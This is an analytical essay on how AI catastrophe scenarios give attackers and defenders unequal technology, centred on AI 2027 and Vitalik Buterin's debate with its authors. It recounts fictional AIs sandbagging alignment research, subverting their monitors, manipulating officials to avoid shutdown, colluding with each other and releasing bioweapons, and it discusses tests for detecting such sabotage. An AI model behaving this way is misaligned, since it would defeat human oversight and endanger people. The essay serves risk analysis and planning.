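# Unequal technology assumptions in AI catastrophe scenarios and how to audit them

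## What does it mean for a scenario to treat attackers and defenders unequally?

An AI catastrophe scenario is a written, dated account of how artificial intelligence might cause mass harm, such as a pandemic, a collapse of electricity and water supplies, or a seizure of power by a few people or by the AI itself. In a wargame, or tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers facing such a scenario, under fixed rules or a facilitator's rulings. A scenario's author has to decide what technology each side has. Many authors give the side doing the harm machines that nobody has built yet and leave everyone else with roughly today's tools, sometimes without giving a reason.

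Much of this writing concerns loss of control, which *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Researchers use "scenario" loosely. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) counts both detailed narratives and structured arguments, such as Dung's five-premise deduction that AI will probably drive humanity extinct by 2100. Such an argument need not date its steps, so comparing what attackers and defenders have at a given moment works much better on narratives.

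### Who writes scenarios, and what for

Some authors are forecasting. Predictive accuracy is the stated goal of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems increasingly automate AI research. Its authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, so games feed stories as well as the other way round. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote theirs as a warning. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* follows an AI named Sable that escapes, releases a virus so that desperate humans will hand it computing power, and ends by making Earth uninhabitable for them, in the summary that *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) offers. (That essay, by a writer with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, is itself a tour of the ways AI could go badly.)

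Governments and think tanks mostly want scenarios that help with planning. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five futures that British departments can use to test their policies, and states that these "are not predictions". The five futures in CFG's *The future of AI*, which run from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, serve the same purpose.

Games let people practise and find out what is missing. The research organisation RAND has run hundreds of them, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game about rogue AI agents that was run four times, with players acting as senior members of the US National Security Council. The researchers recorded which capabilities and plans the players wished they had. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues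 (2026) ran ten exercises about an AI-generated virus with 119 participants, who put better biological surveillance and early warning at the top of their list. AI companies hold exercises too. Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI have worked through scenarios involving massive cyberattacks and political revolts, according to an Axios report relayed in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026). OpenAI commented that such scenarios "are not treated as inevitable".

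How much an unequal assumption matters depends on the scenario's purpose. Officials who want to know which tools they lack this year have good reason to run an exercise with this year's tools. A forecaster who gives defenders those same tools in a scenario set five years from now is predicting that defenses won't improve, and should justify that prediction like any other.

### The two sides and the balance between them

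The attacker is the party that causes the catastrophe, whether a rogue AI, a state or a criminal group. The defenders are everyone who could prevent, limit or survive it, including armies, hospitals, software firms, vaccine makers and grid operators. Both sides can use the same technology, such as a program that finds flaws in software, so whether it counts as offensive or defensive depends on who is using it. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sorts AI applications by use, with automated hacking tools and AI-augmented malware on the offensive side and fraud detection and threat monitoring on the defensive side.

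A scenario has a technology asymmetry when the attacker and defender have different technology on the same date. This is easy to confuse with the offence-defence balance, a term from strategic studies that *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines by the investment each side needs in order to win. If a gang must spend $1 million to break into a hospital network and the hospital must spend $5 million to keep it out, the balance favours offence five to one. That can be true even if both sides have the same technology.

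Other writers define the balance differently. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists stability, extent of damage, vulnerability to coercion and difficulty among the meanings in use, and expresses doubt that a single definition is feasible or even desirable. Cost is the most useful meaning for reading scenarios because it shows that an attacker who invests gains an advantage over a defender who invests nothing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that this is true on any version of the trade-off and rightly calls the conclusion trivial, but much of a scenario's drama can depend on it. If an author lets the attacker's technology advance for five years while holding defences at today's level (the static-defender assumption), the attacker's growing advantage follows from that assumption, so the story is not evidence for that advantage.

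### Five ways to make the sides unequal

The crudest way is to give one side a higher level of capability. In a story set in 2031, for example, an AI might understand proteins well enough to design a virus unlike any in nature, while vaccine makers are still screening candidates by trial and error. Knowledge of how proteins bind would help both sides, but only the attacker has it. Such gaps can also have larger effects than they seem to. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* points out that an attacker or defender with a large enough advantage in intelligence could predict the other's strategy and have moves available that the other has never thought of.

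The sides may also reach the same level of technology on different dates. Suppose that in March 2029 a criminal group starts using AI that finds flaws in banking software, but the banks have no AI that can find the same flaws until 2032. The author has assumed that AI can be used to break software years before it can be used to check it, although both jobs depend on the same advance.

Access is a separate matter, because a technology can exist and still be unavailable to the people who need it. Suppose a company's best model copies itself onto outside servers in 2030. The company still has the original, running on far more computing power than the copy can steal, but the government agency hunting for the copy never gets to use the original. The access lag is the time between the first actor having a capability and a given defender having a comparable one.

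Then there is the speed of deployment. An AI designs new factories in weeks and has them running within the season, while hospitals take as long to install a software patch as they do now. This one is odd once noticed, since pouring concrete is slower than downloading a file. Two delays stand between a defender's access to a capability and any protection from it: build time, to turn the capability into a working defence, and rollout time, to install that defence where people need it. The attacker has to prepare as well. If both sides start from the day the first actor gets the capability, and the attacker is that actor, then

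window of exposure = (access lag + build time + rollout time) − attacker's preparation time.

In an invented example, defenders face an access lag of four months, then need two months to build a defense and nine to roll it out. If the attacker needs three months to prepare, the defenders are exposed for 12 months. A writer can lengthen this period to 15 months without mentioning technology, by setting the attacker's preparation time to zero.

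The last kind of unequal treatment concerns behaviour more than equipment. Suppose an AI blacks out three cities over five months by the same method, changing its plans whenever something goes wrong, while the grid operators in a fourth city change nothing, despite having the warning and the tools to respond. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, recommends checking for this by asking whether the world of the story is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already made the moves that serve it best, given what the others are doing. The fourth city's inaction suggests that this world is not in equilibrium.

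Actual scenarios mix these inequalities. The hospital that patches slowly may also lack access to the best model, and fixing one gap would leave the other in place.

### When the author gives a reason

An asymmetry is explained if the scenario includes a cause for it, such as secrecy, sabotage or slow rollout, and unexplained if it doesn't. The asymmetries in the invented stories above are all unexplained. A sentence or two could supply a cause for each, though the cause usually accounts for less of the asymmetry than the writer hopes.

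| Story | A cause that would explain the gap | What that cause leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New virus, old vaccine methods | The model's makers removed its biological knowledge, and the attacker put it back | Why vaccine makers can't license a full version |
| Banks three years behind the criminals | A defensive tool has to learn from records of AI attacks, and none existed before 2029 | Why learning takes three years once the records exist |
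| Agency never uses the original model | Investigators suspect that the original shares the copy's goals | Why they don't turn to another company's model |
| Factories in weeks, patches in months | Regulators must recertify medical devices after every change | Why the factories need no permits |
| Fourth city ignores three blackouts | Operators keep attacks secret from one another | How they hid three blackouts from the press |

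Theft deserves special suspicion when a scenario uses it to explain why attackers have a model and defenders don't. It explains how the thief got the model, but the owner still has it too.

A scenario can also state an assumption without explaining it. Smith and colleagues set their game 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume that technology would not have changed significantly and that vulnerabilities would be comparable to today's. They state this openly, and it is a fairly mild assumption over so short a period, but they don't name anything that would stop defences from improving while the AI agents in the story become able to spread through the world's infrastructure. The Government Office for Science says more explicitly that it left out any policy response by the British government, so that departments could try out their own. That is a good reason for building the scenarios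 this way, but it doesn't explain why the government in the story fails to respond, and no reader should take the result as a forecast of what happens when a government does. The Office itself includes this condition when it says that AI could cause serious and possibly existential harm "without government intervention".

Defenders in a scenario may fail to act simply because people often do, and the AI Futures Project allows for this. Actors may miss good moves through ignorance or failures of coordination, as long as the author makes the reason explicit. One reader commented on the post that the equilibrium test no longer works when leaders act on ego or whim, citing tariffs and incoherent export controls. The reader has a point about governments, but this seems to be an argument for writing the whim into the story, so that others can judge whether it would last as long as the plot requires.

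An unexplained gap between attackers and defenders may still be realistic, since such gaps can have many real causes. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* observes that many hospitals and city halls can't afford full-time security staff to install patches. Attackers may also adopt AI earlier than their targets do. The lack of an explanation is an omission in the scenario, but it takes evidence to determine whether a true explanation exists.

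### Contradictory, or merely unlikely

A scenario is inconsistent if its parts cannot all be true together. Take a story containing these two statements:

- By June 2030, anyone can hire an AI that does all the work of a software engineer for a dollar an hour.
- In September 2030, hospitals leave known flaws unpatched, solely because software engineers cost too much.

No fact about the world could make both statements true. If the September statement instead gave a six-month certification rule for medical software as its reason, the two would no longer contradict each other. Governments might suspend such a rule in an emergency, which would make the story implausible but still coherent, and a reader who objected to it would have to argue about how regulators behave. Most unexplained asymmetries are not contradictions at first. They become contradictions only when something else in the scenario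 rules out every cause that could explain them, as the dollar-an-hour engineer does in the original version.

Published criticism of scenarios is often about plausibility. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* calls *AI 2027* "much more realistic" than the story of Sable because it relies less on a sudden jump in capability and more on a chain of improving systems inside believable institutions. This is one writer's judgement of realism, not a claim that either story contradicts itself. Such judgements depend on what the writer knows. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes up a proposal from risk analysis to treat plausibility as a combination of how likely an event is and how good the knowledge behind that estimate is. When the Government Office for Science built its original set of scenarios, it removed "implausible or incoherent combinations"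 in a single screening, which is sensible if the aim is a short list. Critics need to separate the two faults, because a consistency audit can find only incoherence, and a story that passes it may still be very unlikely.

Repairing a contradiction can make readers overconfident. Each cause an author adds is another event that has to happen, so it can't make the scenario more probable. Yet the fuller story feels more likely, because people rate events as more probable when they can easily imagine them. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic, and the AI Futures Project warns scenario writers about it.

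The same organisation has described finding an inconsistency in its own draft of a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that codes better than any human. Its writers realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for verifying that the other side had really stopped, and that much of this technology did not exist. They therefore added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. Since the agreement would have been "much harder" rather than impossible, the original draft was perhaps strained more than contradictory. But the error favoured the defenders, because verification is a tool for preventing catastrophe and they had it in the draft without anyone having built it.

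Optimists can make all five of the earlier moves in the defenders' favour. Their story might have AI agents patch every computer in the country overnight while criminals, who can download the same agents, keep sending the clumsy phishing emails of 2024. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* is hopeful overall about cybersecurity, and it does give causes. Cheap AI labour would give even a small charity round-the-clock security staff, and well-meaning actors could hold most of the computing power. Those causes need the same scrutiny as an attacker's secret laboratory, starting with whether the charity installs the agents before the criminals do. In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Vitalik Buterin to write an alternative scenario, including a page on defensive technologies that people could start work on now and that would quietly gather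 momentum. Such a scenario would need to specify who builds those defences, by what date, and why the attacker does not get them too.

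## Does AI 2027 withhold its own technology from the defenders?

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about the last two years of *AI 2027*. The story forks in October 2027, when a committee of company managers and government officials votes on whether to keep using an AI that seems to be working against them. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and in mid-2030 a successor to that AI kills almost everyone. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts the AI's rise for the sake of argument, but asks why people have no better protection against a new disease than they had in 2025, after several years of miraculous technology.

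### Who has what, and when

AI 2027, by the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its American rivals begin three to nine months behind. DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, is about six months behind in mid-2026, and the gap narrows after China steals one of OpenBrain's models. By August 2027 OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power, the other American companies have 50% between them, and China has 10%. From that autumn on, the two sides have very different technology.

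| Date | The future attacker | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2027 | 400,000 linked copies of Agent-5, OpenBrain's newest model | Three older models to monitor it, two of them obsolete and the third its accomplice |
| December 2027 | The trust of Cabinet members, military leaders and powerful members of Congress | Nuclear weapons, a lead in physical capabilities, and probably still the power to switch Agent-5 off |
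| Mid-2028 | Intelligence far beyond any human's, control of OpenBrain's computers, and a pact with DeepCent's AI | Agent-5 itself, as a product; new medicines every week, waiting for regulators |
| End of 2028 | Factories under its direction that make a million robots a month | Well-paid jobs building those factories |
| 2029 | Insect-sized drones that poison soldiers, bird-sized drones that hunt them, new missiles and interceptors | Cures for most diseases, an end to poverty, a luxurious basic income |
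| Mid-2030 | A dozen biological weapons, drones to kill survivors, robots that scan the brains of the dead | A few bunkers and submarines |

In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose a peace deal in which a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. The two governments believe it will serve humanity, but it serves the AIs that designed it. The next year Consensus-1's factories run out of room. It builds around people for about three months, then releases diseases that spread unnoticed and triggers them all at once.

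Superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027, about two and a half years before the attack. The AI Futures Project explains the early part of this delay in a footnote, which says that Agent-5 values reliability over speed because humans with nuclear weapons could still stop it. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, added in an interview on the podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026) that the AI wants an industrial base that can run without people. He also admitted that the team hadn't thought very much about the exact timing. The delay matters to Buterin's argument because people could spend those years installing air filters.

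In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin takes the technology he finds most striking from an infographic beside the scenario's text. He reports that it lists cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, along with mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a machine). By 2030, it lists nanobots and Dyson swarms (fleets of satellites that collect the sun's energy) as "emerging technology". The narrative is vaguer and mentions only "cures for most diseases" in late 2029, though the robots that scan brains the following year imply that something close to uploading exists.

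The authors no longer stand by all of the dates, and even in April 2025 they gave 2027 only as the single most likely year, with medians somewhat later. Their forecasts later moved further out, then partly back. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that real progress has run at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, a few months after the story's somewhat stronger "superhuman coder". The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation, not a forecast, puts superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing decisive to delay it.

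Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that longer timelines leave more room for defence. But delaying every event in the scenario by two or three years also delays the attack, so it doesn't resolve the objection that the attacker gets the new technology and the defenders don't.

### Filters, tests and stronger immune systems

Buterin objects that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put some sensors, lamps and filters into buildings by the same date.

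Buterin starts with airborne disease. Better ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps might cut its transmission fourfold. Constant passive testing could tell people within hours that they were infected, and transmission might fall another threefold if they then stayed away from others. A crude general boost to the immune defences of the nose and lungs might add a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these make a factor of 18, within Buterin's stated range of 10 to 20. He says a reduction of that size would stop every airborne disease now in existence, "even measles", but acknowledges that these are back-of-the-envelope figures.

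Detection is a separate part of the plan. Standard PCR tests find only the genetic sequences they are designed to detect, but machines that sequence whatever genetic material is in the air could pick up an unknown virus. If enough places had such machines, a "quiet-spreading" weapon would probably be detected soon after it began to spread.

Buterin then considers stranger defenses that assume the scenario's own level of technology. People might wear a device that prints and injects a remedy for any infection as it arrives. If mind uploading works, they could swap their bodies for robots and keep a backup on Mars. He concedes that none of his biological measures would stop killer drones or "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules), and that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous no matter what anyone did. He aims only to give an attack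 a high probability of at least partly failing, so that an AI that was already comfortable and powerful might decide not to try it.

That deterrent works only if survivors can retaliate. In December 2027 they still could, and Agent-5 holds off in the story for this reason. By 2030 Consensus-1 has replaced the AIs that ran both countries' military build-ups, so a partly failed attack would harm it much less. Buterin's argument is therefore stronger for the first year after superintelligence than for the year of the attack.

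### How many people would need the protection?

Buterin's factor of 18 applies to people who have the protection, and he doesn't say how many would need it. Epidemiologists measure contagiousness by R0, the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody has any defence. An outbreak shrinks once the actual number, R, falls below 1. If a share c of the population gets the full 18-fold cut and the rest get nothing, then

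R = R0 × [1 − c(1 − 1/18)]

and the outbreak shrinks when

c > (1 − 1/R0) / (1 − 1/18).

The threshold is about 71% of the population for a disease with an R0 of 3 and about 99% for one with an R0 of 15, which is within the range epidemiologists usually quote for measles.

| Share with protection | R if R0 = 3 | R if R0 = 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| 71% | 0.99 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 2.3 |
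| 99% | 0.20 | 0.98 |

Buterin's remark about measles, the more contagious disease, is also fragile. With a tenfold cut, the bottom of his range, R would still be 1.5 even if every person on Earth were covered. The remark holds only if the cut is in the upper half of his range and coverage is nearly universal.

The formula is crude. It multiplies the three factors as if they worked independently, although a person who is already isolating at home gains little from clean air at the office. It treats protection as something people carry with them, when filters and lamps protect rooms. It also assumes that everyone mixes at random, but people without protection would often live near one another, and the disease could keep spreading among them after the national average had passed the threshold. Most of these errors make the defence look stronger than it is, although the formula also leaves out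 the closures and targeted vaccine that early detection could lead to. Even if R is below 1 and the outbreak shrinks, the people infected at the start are still ill, which is a serious limitation against an attacker who begins in many cities at once.

A rollout that reaches 99% is much harder than one that reaches 71%. A rich country might reach 71% by covering offices, schools, hospitals and public transport. Reaching 99% leaves out only 80 million people worldwide, so the rollout also has to cover homes, slums, prisons and villages without reliable electricity, as well as people who refuse.

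The world of *AI 2027* could probably manage even that. Its factory zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and their economy doubles in about a year or less. If monthly output grows at the same rate, they will make about 30 million more robots by the middle of 2030, or one for every 250 people alive. That seems like enough to fit a great many filters. Under the scenario's own assumptions, then, the defence wouldn't fail for lack of labour, but the robots take their orders from Agent-5 and later from Consensus-1, so somebody would have to get them to do the work.

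### Three preconditions

Buterin sees this difficulty and says that his countermeasures depend on three conditions:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
2. Consensus-1 can't hack every country's or city's defences and switch them off at once.
3. Consensus-1 doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

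He thinks the first could go either way, depending on whether governments buy everything from one supplier or choose a mix of local and open-source systems over the next few years. He spends most of his remaining effort on the other two, which pessimists tend to treat as lost causes.

Buterin thinks defence eventually wins in cybersecurity. While only the attacker has a superintelligent bug-finder, the attacker will find plenty of bugs. Once everyone has such tools, developers will run them before releasing code and find the same bugs first. Some flaws would survive because people have trouble specifying what they want a program to do, and others because companies would use the gains to write more code instead of safer code. Buterin doubts that either problem applies to the small, critical systems that keep people alive. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400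 times human speed can't produce secure code for those systems, perhaps superintelligence is less powerful than AI 2027 assumes.

His evidence for this is thin. It is a chart of falling bug rates per thousand lines of code, which an AI research tool compiled assuming top-quality security techniques. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most clever people in the field. The dilemma is a stronger argument, but it assumes that the copies want to write secure code, and in the story they don't.

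Formal verification might get around that. An AI supplies a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and a much simpler program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, rejects this approach, expecting a superintelligence to exploit bugs in the proof-checker or mislead people about what its tools do. It is hard to believe that a checker small enough for a few experts to read line by line would have such bugs. The risk of misunderstanding is real, though, and Buterin concedes the same weakness when he says that human intentions are complicated.

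To counter persuasion, he wants a more fragmented internet and an AI on each person's device that is loyal to that person. His example is a Taiwanese app, Message Checker, which scans messages on the phone for suspicious links and rumours. If the decisive choices all fall within one election cycle, as in *AI 2027*, it may be enough if only politicians, civil servants and some programmers have a good personal AI in time.

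Most of the persuasion in AI 2027 is of a kind that no scam filter would flag. The AI Futures Project deliberately avoided hypnotic arguments that could turn anyone. Agent-5 lobbies in ordinary ways and gives officials better advice than they have ever had. Critics point out that it plays down arguments against its own interests, but hardly anyone listens because their evidence is circumstantial. A second AI of similar ability might find better evidence, but it would then have to convince people who spend hours a day with Agent-5 and like it.

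The first and third preconditions fail in the race ending, where Consensus-1 gets its building permits through "the total capture of government and media". Buterin presents his essay as a critique of the final attack, but his defences could work only if something had gone differently by about 2028. His argument therefore depends more on who controls the technology by 2030 than on what it could do.

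### Nobody else's AI

In his main reply, Kokotajlo accepts much of the technical case. He agrees that careful preparation could foil bioweapons, or any other single method of attack, and that a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could deploy the countermeasures quickly enough. But he doesn't think such a company would exist.

In Kokotajlo's version of 2028, the leading AIs and their companies absorb their competitors, partner with them or squash them. Almost all the wonders of 2028 and 2029 then come from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs, which all pursue goals that humans don't share. He therefore sees no contradiction between a cure for ageing and a population without protection, since the same AIs decide which inventions people get. He calls the consolidation his "headcanon", a fan's word for a belief about a story that the story never confirms. The American projects do merge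 in the slowdown ending, but he writes that in the race ending "we don't really talk about it".

Loyal personal AIs wouldn't be available either, because in this ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Some academics or minor companies might work it out in 2028, but by then OpenBrain's AIs could be tying them up with regulation and distractions. DeepCent's models might be clever enough to check Agent-5's advice, but they are misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese AI's analysis anyway.

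Even if a friendly rival survived, Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be too much for it to overcome during such rapid progress, because the stronger AI might find a strategy the weaker one had missed or a way to undermine its countermeasures. He would feel better if several American companies were within three months of the leader. Even then, at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months.

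He also argues that Buterin's preconditions might be enough to prevent a sudden, total victory for Consensus-1, but might not be enough to win the war that followed. France could have a power grid that no AI can hack and still face an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies. That seems right if Consensus-1 is willing to fight, though secure French networks might at least make it hesitate.

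Kokotajlo suspects that reality would be messier than the clean decapitation strike in the scenario's ending, and says the authors were under pressure to keep things simple and the word count low. Lifland went further, telling AXRP that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing all humans below 50%, since keeping them alive would require so little of it.

### Would six months matter?

Tom Davidson, who also joined the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts that a six-month lead would be decisive. He argues that rolling out physical infrastructure and carrying out an AI takeover both take years, so a defender who starts six months late misses only a small part of that time. He sees this as a reason to oppose merging everything into a single national AI project, and to be happier about a world in which only one company solves alignment.

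The story's dates support him. A company six months behind OpenBrain in December 2027 would have its own superintelligence in June 2028, two years before the attack. That six-month access lag is short compared with the attacker's preparation time of two and a half years.

However, that preparation time isn't fixed. Consensus-1 waits because it has no rival and loses almost nothing by waiting. If it saw a friendly AI installing sensors and filters around the world, each month of delay would make its attack less likely to work, so it would have a reason to attack early. It might then attack with fewer robots and a greater risk of failure. That would still help the defenders, but subtracting six months from thirty doesn't show how long they would be safe. And if Kokotajlo is right that the stronger AI would come up with something the weaker one never considered, we can't conclude much from the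 timing.

### Would anyone notice the sabotage?

Abram Demski, another commenter, thinks the AIs could fail to produce the technologies that threatened their plans, or produce poor versions. Davidson thinks this might expose them. OpenBrain's employees don't want to die, so they could ask one of its AIs for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. If the experts' list included a brilliant idea that the AI's list lacked, that would be evidence of sabotage, which the company could then train against.

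Kokotajlo answers with an analogy to OpenAI. Many people want the company to adopt rules that stop a few executives and politicians from gaining unaccountable power. OpenAI has quite possibly adopted none of the ten measures that outside experts would rank highest, yet this doesn't persuade the public that it is evil. Similarly, Consensus-1 could run showy defence projects and neglect the ones that would work. Some employees would suspect the truth, but they couldn't convince enough colleagues.

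Lukas Finnveden objected that the analogy understates the employees' power. He argued that OpenAI can ignore a few non-profits but would struggle to ignore most of civil society plus the US government, and that OpenBrain's staff, if united, would have similar influence over their own AI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if the company's staff all wanted defensive technology and distrusted Agent-5, but he had been imagining leaders who trust Agent-5 and worry instead about China, terrorists and competitors. Davidson thought OpenBrain was unlikely to make the effort that his test requires.

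One scene in *AI 2027* favours Kokotajlo. In September 2027 OpenBrain catches Agent-4 at sabotage. Agent-3, the older model that tests it, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added to its workings, as though it had been using some of its intelligence to do the work badly. After human researchers learn of this and other warning signs, the safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4. The committee hears the evidence, considers how close DeepCent is, and carries on using it. Davidson's test might well catch Agent-5 too, but someone in authority would have to act on the result while a competitor was two or three months behind.

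### More AIs, or more conspirators

Having more groups of AIs may not solve the problem of one group controlling everything. Finnveden warns that several misaligned superintelligences, with no trustworthy one among them, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. *AI 2027* includes a small version of this, the pact between Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI. Demski adds that even hundreds of companies would be training their models with similar methods on similar data, so the models might not differ much.

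Davidson asks why the AIs would make a deal with one another rather than with humans, when a single defector could expose the others. Humans can also offer contracts under laws they intend to keep obeying. Conspirators can't, and an AI in the middle of a coup has shown its partners that its promises are unreliable. Finnveden agrees that offering deals is worth trying, but he doubts that people would credibly offer a large share of future resources. He also expects that, beyond some level of AI capability, people couldn't tell which faction was lying about the other.

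Neither of them has much evidence, because nobody has observed superintelligences bargaining. But the exchange weakens Buterin's comparison, since the second-strongest AI will install the filters only if it wants people to live or if someone has offered it a better deal than the strongest AI has.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's contribution was shorter and more general, and he said he hadn't yet read Buterin's essay. He asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI why nobody had already built a defensive AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis. He also pointed out that after Covid-19, governments didn't shut down gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new or stronger abilities, let alone invest massively in fast defences.

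Two examples can't establish how often defences come too late, but they show that it can happen without sabotage, because people often fail to build protection that they could build. This would fit the mood of 2029 in the story, when each week without treachery makes everyone more trusting. It fits the economics less well, because governments after Covid had to find money and workers for every air filter, and a world with tens of millions of robots would need much less of both.

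### What the story explains and what came later

Most of these replies appeared three months after the scenario's April 2025 release, in answer to a critic.

| Gap | Reason in the published story | Reason that Kokotajlo gave later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials have no trustworthy AI to set against Agent-5 | OpenBrain's attempts at alignment fail, and Agent-5 wins the leadership's trust | Outsiders who try to build a loyal AI are too late, and may face obstruction |
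| China's AI protects nobody | It makes a pact with Agent-5, and Consensus-1 replaces both | None needed |
| Other American companies produce no rival | None | They merge with the leader, become partners or go under in 2028 |
| Medicine leaps ahead while protection against epidemics stands still | Slow regulators and general complacency, neither tied to epidemics | The AIs neglect or sabotage any defence that would work |
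| Other countries can't resist | The AI captures government and media | Secure networks wouldn't defeat the robot armies |

Defensive technology does improve in AI 2027, which includes drone-hunting drones, new missile interceptors and a public release of Agent-5. Buterin therefore isn't quite fair when he summarizes it as a story in which the leading AI's capabilities soar while everyone else's stay in roughly the same place. The scenario also explains why the central inequality remains. People get access to the attacker's intelligence, but it isn't on their side. The AI Futures Project gives the same explanation in its short summary of the ending: some people keep resisting, others discredit them, and the AI has enough influence over the US government to avoid a shutdown.

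Sabotage of medical defences would be a modest addition to the scenario. In the published text, Agent-4 sabotages alignment research and Agent-5 subverts the system that monitors it, so a reader could guess that they would also sabotage epidemic protection. But one sentence in the chapter on 2029 would have made this clear, and without it the list of cures looks like an oversight.

AI 2027's race ending never mentions the other American companies after the fork, which is a real gap because Buterin's second-strongest AI would have to come from one of them. They hold half of the world's AI computing power in August 2027. A month earlier they release models close to what OpenBrain had in January, which puts them about six months behind. OpenBrain may have pulled further ahead after the fork, since its AIs are by then speeding up its algorithmic research about 50-fold. The government also has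 a contingency plan to seize the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, and Lifland told AXRP that a company with the government's favour could probably crush its competitors. Consolidation is therefore plausible, but the race ending does not describe it.

How much this gap matters depends on whether the rivals' AIs are aligned. If they would all have joined the conspiracy, the story ends the same way with or without them. If even one company had a trustworthy model, what happened to that model might decide whether anyone survives. Buterin comes close to saying this when he writes that defence is unrealistic in exactly those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. *AI 2027* describes such a world, and he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely it is and whether people can still avoid it.

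The authors have moved towards his view on that question. Lifland says they chose a single leader because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they began writing in early 2024. They noticed the race tightening before they published, but changing this would have affected the whole scenario. He now thinks a close race is more likely, and that more companies might mean more AIs available to watch for rogue ones. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a variant in which two competitors trail OpenBrain by only one month. China's consolidation of its AI companies, which the original story dates to mid-2026, doesn't seem to have happened either, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the plan that Kokotajlo's team now recommends, in which the United States and China use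 the years before superintelligence partly to spread the technology's power widely.

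## What do other written scenarios assume about defenders?

In *AI 2027*, people can use a superintelligence, but it works against them. Other writers give defenders different tools, and some expect the defenders to cope.

The following texts cover much of the range. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's story of Sable, the escaped AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), ends in human extinction. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND examines what an AI would have to overcome to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more hopeful in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The AI Futures Project replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Kapoor, Bommasani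 and Narayanan set out a newer version of the hopeful position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026).

The selection of five texts favours prominent ones whose authors disagree with one another, so it can reveal patterns but not how common any assumption is. The Sable story is a narrative, but the other four texts are arguments about what could happen and give few dates, so "at the time" in the table is sometimes imprecise.

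| Text | Attacker's best technology | Defenders' best technology at the time | Cause of the gap | Do defenders adapt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Sable story | An escaped AI that can design a new virus | The same AI, which they ask for cures | The company that built it was careless | Yes, in the way the AI intended |
| RAND's extinction study | An AI that would need control of weapons, factories or robots | Little beyond today's: monitoring, distance and isolation | None, since the study lists what an attacker would need | Survivors isolate themselves |
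| Narayanan and Kapoor | Widely available models, or ones that attackers train themselves | Similar models, plus filters, scanners and screening | Slow adoption, above all in high-risk work | Yes, with help from markets and regulators |
| AI Futures Project | Superintelligence, which AI companies reach first | Whatever AI the government and military have adopted | AI companies face the fewest obstacles to using new models | Yes, and quickly, but the AI influences how |
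| Kapoor and colleagues | Highly capable models that anyone can get | The same models | Slow human and organisational change | Only if institutions reform |

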